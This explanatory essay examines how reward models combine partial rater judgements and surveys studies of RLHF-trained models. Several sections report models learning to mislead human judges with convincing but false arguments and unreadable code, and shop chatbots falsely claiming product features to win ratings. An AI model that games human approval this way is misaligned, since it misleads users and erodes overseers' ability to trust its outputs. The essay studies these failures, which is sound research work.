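Ordinary Bradley–Terry training provably combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the other answers in the set. With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the learned rewards rank answers exactly by Borda count.

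We can work out what this means for the three fields. Assume that raters toss a coin when two answers are equally good on the claim they understand. An answer's Borda count is then a constant plus half of

0.7 × law + 0.2 × chemistry + 0.1 × statistics

where each field scores 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward model has weighted each field by the share of raters who understand it. A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.3, and any answer that is right on the law outranks any answer that isn't.

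Pooling works better than the vote between A and B suggests, because an answer that is right in all three fields ranks highest. Pooled partial judgements therefore favour the better answer when a model can improve in one field without getting worse in another. The weights mislead only when the model has to trade one field off against another, for instance because it has room to explain just one of them properly. A field that no rater understands has a weight of zero.

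However, the calculation assumes that raters ignore what they can't follow. Suppose two answers are equally good on law and statistics, but one states false chemistry confidently and the other states correct chemistry hesitantly. The 20% who know chemistry choose the correct answer. If the confident tone sways everyone else, the false answer wins 80 to 20.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot asks its users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer something else, so training removes information that the poorer users badly need. The same could happen with a well-written answer that contains a dangerous chemical instruction. If 80% of raters value the answer 1 point above the alternative for its prose,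 and the 20% who see the danger value it 10 points below, the answer wins 80% of comparisons even though raters value it 1.2 points less on average (0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2).

Asking raters for scores instead of choices would fix that case, but not the vote between A and B. If each rater gives 1 point for a correct claim in their field, A averages 0.7 and B averages 0.3. Siththaranjan and colleagues use expected utility, the average over contexts, as their standard of comparison. That makes sense when raters have different needs. But when they understand different parts of a response, the average has to be taken over claims, because averaging over raters gives too much weight to fields that more raters know.

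Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking of answers by average rater score from comparisons alone, however many there are. The ambiguity found with a single evaluator therefore extends to a whole pool. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average score if hidden context independently adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's score. Raters' lack of understanding is unlikely to do that when one answer is plain and the other technical.

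One proposed remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores. In a test, raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and the model was not told which was which. A measure of how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure indicated that the ratings depended on information the model lacked.

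They then ranked answers by the bottom of each distribution (the 1st percentile). On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. The better of two versions of the new method did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was only slightly lower (66%, compared with 68%).

A developer could use the same spread in scores to find answers that chemists reject and everyone else likes, and send those to a specialist. The spread wouldn't show who was right, since a true claim that contradicts a popular belief also divides raters. Raters might not disagree about a claim that none of them understands.

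In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two people who rate coffee, one of whom likes it iced and the other hot. A model trained on their pooled choices learned to serve it lukewarm, which neither of them likes. In a similar test with text, one simulated rater liked short sentences and the other long ones, and the trained model often wrote medium ones. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers without a record of who had made each choice, but the same approach failed on the text.

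Liu and colleagues describe versions of the Bradley–Terry formula that account for differences between raters by multiplying the reward difference by a reliability parameter for each person. One number per person is too coarse for the solvent question, because someone who knows only the law is reliable on one claim and uninformative on the other two. The model would need a number for each person in each field. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) found that training pipelines choose annotators and combine their judgements in very different ways, often without explaining why, so current practice offers little guidance.

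### When a majority is more reliable than its members

The case for pooling goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each member of a group chooses between two options, is right with the same probability above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. Then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of nine is right 73% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. The effect reverses when the probability is below one half, so if each person is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

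Independence requires more than keeping raters from communicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. Raters who read the same answer, for example, may all be swayed by its tone.

Suppose a confident tone is a good guide to the truth for 80% of claims and misleading for the other 20%. Each rater is right 70% of the time on the first group and 30% on the second:

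| Raters | Right when tone is a good guide | Right when tone misleads | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Pooling raises average accuracy but can never bring it above 80%, and it lowers accuracy on the misleading claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reflects a general tension. Votes become independent only if we look separately at each set of shared circumstances, such as a misleading tone, but in some of those circumstances most people are wrong.

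Pools can still work well when everyone in them is competent. According to *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on collective judgement, the majority verdict of independent dermatologists on skin cancer can be more accurate than the diagnosis of the best individual among them. The dermatologists had all trained to make that diagnosis, but most people who rate technical answers haven't trained to judge them.

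Panels of AI judges show how much shared errors can cost. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. Established methods of reweighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy across the datasets tested.

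Human annotators came out as more independent, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three main datasets. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so an error that most of them shared would be counted as right.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models chose the correct answer to 98.4% of multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. As with the solvent question, the pool contained knowledge that the vote didn't capture. Choosing judges from different companies may not help much, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between providers as within one.

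### Why less informed raters may do better to abstain

Suppose each rater has a 10% chance of understanding a claim, and those who understand it are always right. The accuracy of the majority then depends on what the others do:

| What the other raters do | Majority of 101 raters is right | Majority of 1,001 raters is right |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Guess at random | 84% | 99.9% |
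| Choose wrongly 60% of the time | 21% | Under 1% |

A large enough pool averages out random guesses, but not a bias that raters share. Here the pool tends towards the wrong verdict once more than 56% of the uninformed raters choose wrongly, because the informed tenth is then too small to offset their errors.

Even when guessing leaves the correct answer with the higher score, it shrinks that answer's lead in a reward model. It turns near-unanimity among informed raters into a 55–45 split, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a reward difference of only 0.2. A small advantage in style could outweigh that difference.

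*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) showed that uninformed voters can have good reason to abstain even if voting is no burden and they have a strong opinion. In its introductory example, voters choose between the status quo and a new policy. Everyone prefers the new policy if its cost is low and the status quo if that cost is high. At least one voter knows the cost, and the rest think there is a 90% chance that it is high.

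Uninformed voters do best to abstain and leave the decision to people who know. If they all voted for the status quo, one of their votes could change the result only when informed voters had supported the new policy. Informed voters do that only when the policy is cheap, so the uninformed vote would matter only when it was wrong. If the uninformed all voted for the new policy instead, each would again want to switch. If the other uninformed voters abstain, one uninformed vote matters only when there is exactly one informed voter, and then only by opposing that person.

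Feddersen and Pesendorfer wanted to explain why voters skip parts of the ballot. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment, even though amendments came first on the ballot. Their model also predicts that large elections will almost always produce the result that fully informed voters would have chosen. *The Swing Voters Curse in the Laboratory* tested the theory with real people and found that turnout and decision quality closely matched its predictions, although individuals varied.

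The argument applies to raters only if at least one of them in the pool understands the claim. If none of them does and they all abstain, the claim goes unscored, though that is less misleading than a confident guess. Panel size also matters. *Aggregating Information by Voting*, which considers degrees of expertise, notes that a voter in a small election can reasonably expect to be among the best informed. With three to five raters per comparison, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, a rater with partial knowledge may be the best judge available and should probably answer.

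Letting raters abstain from whole comparisons wouldn't help with the solvent question, because every rater has a well-founded preference. They would have to abstain on individual claims. Most preference datasets allow neither kind of abstention, so raters who would rather leave a judgement to others have to submit a guess.

### Learning from specialists who can only rule answers out

A specialist who can't give the right answer may still know that a particular answer is wrong. A cardiologist might recognise that a patient's illness isn't a heart condition without being able to say what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from judgements like this, called complementary labels.

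Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the correct answer is the one in that specialist's field. If the specialist says yes, the question gets an ordinary label. If not, it gets a complementary label, which rules out one answer.

For questions with complementary labels, let W = 1 if the model chose an option that the specialist did not rule out, and W = 0 if it chose the one they did. Call the model's accuracy a. When the model is right, W is always 1. When it is wrong, the specialist has ruled out one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that it was the model's choice is 1/(K − 1). So

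E[W] = a + (1 − a) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for a gives

accuracy = (K − 1) × E[W] − (K − 2)

With four options and E[W] = 0.95, accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85. The correction matters because even a model that guessed at random would have an E[W] of 0.75.

The derivation assumes uniformity, meaning the specialist is equally likely to rule out each wrong option. Choosing specialists at random guarantees this if they always answer correctly. Uniformity fails if they tend to rule out absurd options that the model would never choose. Suppose the model's accuracy is 0.85, but its wrong answers are ruled out half as often as uniformity implies. E[W] would then be 0.975, and the formula would give an accuracy of 0.925. Specialists who skip borderline cases could cause the same overestimate, since the model may get those cases wrong.

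Complementary labels also contain less information. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes

1 + (K − 2)/accuracy

complementary ones, which is about 3.4 in the example. The number rises quickly with more options and a weaker model. One of the researchers' tests asked a model to assign Japanese financial reports to 16 industries, and its accuracy was around 22%. At that level, each ordinary label is worth about 65 complementary ones. On the original set of 496 reports, the estimate from complementary labels alone had a standard error of 16 percentage points. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two kinds of label and giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

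They also used the estimates to guide programs that automatically search for better ways to organise AI systems. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, which suggests that such labels can help improve AI systems as well as measure them. But no specialists took part in the experiments. The researchers generated the labels from known answers, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how reliably real specialists can tell when something is outside their field.

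The method also needs questions with one correct option that belongs to one field. The solvent question has three claims in three fields, and a lawyer who finds nothing wrong with the legal claim hasn't ruled out anything about the chemistry. A developer would first have to turn each claim into a separate question and would still need someone who knows chemistry.

### Weighting judgements by confidence

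Raters could also say how sure they are. The developer could then give less weight to a person's less confident choices, or to people whose confidence is poorly calibrated. (A person is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the claims they are 90% sure about are true.) AISI's research agenda lists this kind of weighting as an open problem, and AISI also asks whether pooling the weighted judgements would improve alignment.

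The theory is well established. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, describe this kind of vote as optimal if people's confidence ratings are accurate and independent. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* gives the best weight for someone with confidence C as

log(C / (1 − C))

Suppose one rater is 95% sure that a claim is true, and two others are each 70% sure that it is false. Their weights are 2.94, 0.85 and 0.85, so the first rater outvotes the other two. If true and false were equally likely beforehand, the claim has a 78% chance of being true. A rater who is 50% sure gets a weight of zero, so abstaining is a special case of this method.

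Weighting raters' overall choices by their confidence still favours A over B, because the raters who know the law have good reason to be confident that A is right about it. If they rated each claim separately, they could report 95% confidence on the law and 50% on everything else. The pooled rating of the chemistry would then depend only on the raters who know chemistry.

Miscalibration can undo the benefit. Three lay raters who are each 90% sure of a false claim have a combined log-odds weight of 6.6, so they outvote a specialist who is 99% sure that it is false (4.6). If the same confident sentence persuaded all three, the formula also counts one piece of evidence three times.

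How well confidence predicts accuracy depends on the task. In *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation*, weighting people's rankings by confidence did no better than weighting them equally, because confidence didn't reliably predict who was right. *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance* distinguishes "kind" tasks, where confidence and accuracy go together, from "wicked" ones, where they don't. Most of its tasks were kind. Judging persuasive answers in an unfamiliar field may well be a wicked task, since Shekar and colleagues' readers felt they understood inaccurate medical answers as well as accurate ones. There is little direct evidence on whether someone well calibrated in one field is also well calibrated in another.

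Confidence can also help decide who should judge. Jain and colleagues had people judge only the sentences where the AI fact-checker's confidence was low. Accuracy rose, even though a majority vote of people on all the sentences (80.6% right) did worse than the checker alone. This worked because the checker's confidence was fairly well calibrated, and because people's accuracy fell less than the checker's on the low-confidence sentences.

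A developer who wanted to use raters' confidence could test it in each field by mixing in claims that specialists had already checked. Suppose lay raters say they are 90% sure about 200 chemistry claims but are right about only 60% of them. Each rater's weight on chemistry should then be 0.4 instead of 2.2, and three lay raters would no longer outvote the specialist. The test claims would have to be as hard and as persuasive as the real ones, or the raters would look better calibrated than they are.

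## What happens when a model is trained on such ratings

Training a model on these ratings changes the answers it gives next. If obscure wording raises ratings, the model will use more of it. Raters will then understand a smaller share of its claims, and errors may collect in the parts they can't follow. For a fixed set of answers, a specialist can estimate how much the skipped claims distort the scores by checking a sample of them, but that estimate may no longer be accurate after training.

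### One score, several explanations

Suppose a model's answers make 100 claims each, of which 20 are false. Raters understand 50 of the claims and judge those correctly, and half of the errors are among them. The table compares this model with three versions that training might produce:

| Version | Claims understood | False among these | False among the unrated | Rated-only score | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
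| Before training | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Errors moved to obscure claims | 50 | 2 | 18 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| False claims reworded obscurely | 42 | 2 | 18 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Visible errors corrected | 50 | 2 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

A model could raise its score without making its answers more accurate. It could make fewer errors in claims that raters can follow and more in the others, or it could make the same claims as before but put eight of the false ones in terms that raters don't know. Correcting eight errors that raters can see would improve the answers, but it earns the same score, 0.96, as shifting those errors to claims that raters can't follow.

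Training on such ratings can shift a model's errors into passages that raters don't understand, even if the model doesn't plan it. Developers typically sample several answers, score them and adjust the model so that the higher-scoring ones become more likely. If two answers have 20 errors each, the one with more of them in those passages scores higher, and the writing habits that produced it become more common.

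Changing how unrated claims count helps only partly. If each counts as half true, the score rises from 0.65 to 0.73 when the model moves errors from rated claims to unrated ones, and to 0.69 when it rewords false claims so that raters leave them unrated. If each counts as false, rewording doesn't raise the score, but moving errors still raises it from 0.40 to 0.48. That rule would also encourage the model to leave out correct technical material.

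Training can also make corrections out of date. Suppose a specialist finds before training that 80% of the unrated claims are true. Applying that figure to an answer that scores 0.96 after training gives 0.50 × 0.96 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.88. This estimate is right if training corrected the visible errors, but 0.08 too high if it moved them into the unrated claims. To find out which happened, someone has to check a new sample after training.

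### Judges with three or ten minutes

The proofs about deceptive inflation show that training can favour hidden failures, but not how often this happens in practice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human judges. The study trained small open-weight models on two tasks with known answers. In question answering, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In programming, it wrote a Python program. The program counted as correct if it passed all of a benchmark's tests for that problem, of which there were 34 on average.

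The training rewards imitated human judgement. For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This rule predicted people's verdicts better than correctness did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.49, respectively).

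For the main results, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers used 250 questions for each task and didn't tell the judges whether the model produced an output before or after training.

| Before and after training | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
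|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. But judges approved wrong answers 24.1 percentage points more often after the model was trained with the task-specific reward, and wrong programs 18.3 points more often. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain them. Judges did worse than random guessing when they evaluated the model trained with the task-specific reward.

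The judges put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes for question answering both before and after training. For programs from the trained model, they took slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most judges still made more errors with the trained model, including nine of the ten who judged programs, although with so few people that result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

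In question answering, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or even supported the other answer, but after training it was more convincing and the model's arguments contradicted themselves less.

The programs better illustrate the problem of partial understanding. After training, the model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so judges found it harder to follow the logic and relied on tests instead. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test its judge wrote.

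Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the same questions. Those models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that judges approved rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem.

The judges gave one verdict on each output, so the experiment can't show whether errors moved from claims the judges understood to claims they didn't. The code became less readable with training, which suggests that the judges understood less of it, but nobody asked them how much they understood.

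### Stories that the model couldn't read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They found that the question-answering code cut each passage, usually a story, to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage's length. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story.

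The model therefore usually couldn't learn which answer was right, and the reward model couldn't have identified it. When the critics repeated the original training, their models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question, so training could only improve how convincing the argument sounded.

They then re-ran the version with the general reward model, but gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, it had stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

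In another test, the critics restored the faults but kept the newer model and the reasoning step. Accuracy stayed near chance, as they expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Including the full story therefore explains why the model learned to answer correctly, but some other change must explain why the decline disappeared. The critics also define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, which excludes what Wen and colleagues found, a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat.

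Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did no human study, partly because each run took eight specialised processors about three days. They dispute whether the original training resembled normal practice, but their results don't contradict the finding that people approved more wrong answers after it. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

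The original authors replied that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They said judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. The critics answered that those judges had other aids, and that the paper didn't mention that stories had been withheld or shortened. The original authors also defended shortening stories, saying that popular training software often truncates long inputs and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid it. They still consider the misleading behaviour unintended.

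A reward model that never sees the story is like a rater who can't judge any of an answer's factual claims, so the question-answering result illustrates that extreme. It is less informative about answer A, on blood-pressure tablets, where the rater can judge four of the ten claims and the model may know the pharmacology well. The re-run suggests that a model can gain more from being right than from sounding right if the reward contains enough information about truth.

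The programming result has fewer problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The critics didn't retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

### A shop assistant trained on satisfaction

Reward models can also fail when the AI knows facts that the rater doesn't. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers of an imaginary online shop. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution but could see only the prices, while the chatbot usually had the full specifications. The claim "this television has 8K resolution" is easy to read, but the customer can't tell whether it is true, so R = 0 in the relevant sense.

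A larger language model played the customer during training. It talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy and rated the service. No people took part at this stage, so the results show the effects of training on ratings from one kind of simulated rater.

In a follow-up, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how often one of the chatbots said that the cheapest item had the feature the customer wanted:

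| What the chatbot's information said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also wanted to know whether the chatbot had lost track of the facts or just stopped reporting them. They asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is

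1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

so it is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. It rose from 0.379 to 0.665. The researchers conclude that training mainly changed what the chatbot was willing to say, and not what it took to be true. These probabilities are only an indirect measure of what a model represents internally.

Some of the harm came from statements that were literally true. A chatbot might mention an investment fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risk. In the shop, customers scored 1 for buying a suitable item, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable item. Those who received misleading truths like this scored 0.49 points lower before training and 0.89 lower after it, allowing for other kinds of misleading language. A rater who judged one claim at a time would mark these statements as true, so understanding every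 claim wouldn't remove the problem.

The effect was much smaller outside the shopping setting. Misleading truths, unsupported claims, vague qualifiers and empty rhetoric each became about 8 to 10 percentage points more common in 2,400 scenarios where AI assistants gave other kinds of advice. Another language model classified the statements, and people often disagreed about which ones belonged in these categories.

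### Ratings after the outcome

*RLHS* proposed asking for ratings later. In this version of the training, the simulated customer rated the chatbot only after buying something and learning whether it had the desired feature, so the rating no longer depended on trusting the chatbot's claim.

The researchers then tested the results on 200 people, who used either a chatbot trained on immediate ratings or one trained on ratings after the outcome:

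| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. Yet those who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than they would have by buying nothing. The study used only ten scenarios, but the difference in outcomes was large and statistically clear.

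Outcomes during training were also simulated, and a simulation can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by making the customer too optimistic. But a simulator that is wrong about how two drugs interact will still reward false advice about them.

Waiting for outcomes also misses some bad answers. Customers who didn't buy learned nothing more, so a chatbot could talk someone out of a suitable purchase without being penalized. Someone who takes a painkiller with blood-pressure tablets for a week may feel fine even though what they were told about the interaction was false. The method works best when a false claim soon leads to a visible disappointment.

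### Errors that survive training

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) discuss using AI agents to research how to make future AI systems safe. They argue that if developers train these agents on human approval, reviewers will penalise the mistakes they notice, so the mistakes that remain will mostly be those that reviewers are "least likely to catch". More training could make these mistakes even harder to spot. This prediction is based on reasoning rather than measurements of trained agents.

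Errors can become more concentrated in the unrated claims even while a model improves. In the example with 100 claims, half of the original 20 errors were in unrated claims. After the model corrected eight errors in the rated claims, 10 of the remaining 12 (83%) were in unrated ones. The argument by Bowkis and colleagues applies fully to this model. Concluding that training also makes the unrated part worse requires another assumption, such as that persuasive writing sometimes conflicts with accuracy or that effort spent on one part leaves less for another.

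When errors are concentrated in the part of an answer that a reviewer doesn't understand, extrapolating from the rest still underestimates the total. A reviewer who finds 2 errors in the 50 claims they understand might expect 4 in the whole answer. The actual total would be 12 if the model had corrected the errors the reviewer could see, and 20 if it had moved them into the claims the reviewer doesn't understand.

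To measure the shift directly, researchers could run the study proposed earlier before and after training a model on lay ratings, collecting specialists' verdicts and raters' reports on each claim. This would show separately whether raters understood fewer claims after training and whether the claims they couldn't judge had become less accurate. Training a second copy of the model on specialists' ratings of the same questions would show how much of the change came from gaps in the lay raters' understanding. None of the experiments described here did this.

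### When gaps work like a random audit

There is a good argument that partial understanding could be harmless if the model can't predict which claims a rater will understand. Suppose the rater understands half of the claims in an answer. The model can't put its errors where the rater won't notice them, so the understood claims act as a random sample of the answer, and the model can raise its average score only by making more of the claims true. A tax office that audits a random half of returns can discourage cheating on all of them for the same reason.

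The average share of claims that raters understand matters less than how easy it is to predict which ones they understand. Suppose a false claim raises an answer's score by 0.2 points by making it more appealing, but lowers the score by 1 point if the rater sees that the claim is false. The claim raises the score on average if the chance of being noticed is below 20%. If raters have a 50% chance of understanding any claim, a false claim lowers the score by 0.3 points on average. Now suppose they understand 90% of plain claims and 10% of technical ones, with equally many of each. They still understand 50% of claims overall, but a false technical claim now raises the score by 0.1 points on average.

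Training can still discourage false claims even if the model can roughly tell which claims are hard for raters to understand. If raters understood 60% of plain claims and 40% of technical ones, a false technical claim would still lose 0.2 points. Differences in what raters know could therefore protect against some errors.

Much of what raters understand seems predictable from the text. Workers more often skipped the consumer complaints that a statistical classifier was uncertain about. Technical vocabulary should be at least as good a clue. Wen and colleagues' programs often passed unseen tests that judges wrote later. The model needed no information about the individual judges, because people tend to write simple tests and training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests.

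Even when raters are chosen at random, some kinds of claim are checked more often than others. In the question about pouring a solvent down the drain, 70% of raters understood the legal claim, 20% the chemistry and 10% the statistics. With the same point values as before, a false legal claim loses 0.5 points on average, a false chemical claim breaks even and a false statistical claim gains 0.1. Training therefore rewards false statistical claims on average, even though the model has no information about which rater will score its response.

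Even a random audit can mislead developers who select answers after seeing the ratings. Suppose a model writes 16 drafts, each with 20 errors in 100 claims, and raters judge a random half of the claims in each draft. A typical draft has 10 errors in the judged half, but the best-rated one will have only six or seven and score about 0.87, although its true share of correct claims is still 0.80. The model can't learn to reproduce this chance result, but a developer who publishes the winning draft's score will overstate its accuracy.

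A developer could audit claims more evenly by picking them at random after the model has written its answer and sending each one to a specialist in that field. Because specialists are expensive, they might check only 5% of claims. In the example, the penalty for a false claim would then have to be more than 4 points instead of 1 to outweigh its 0.2 points of appeal. With such a large penalty, the model would also lose more points when a specialist wrongly rejected a correct claim, which could discourage it from making correct claims that a specialist might reject.
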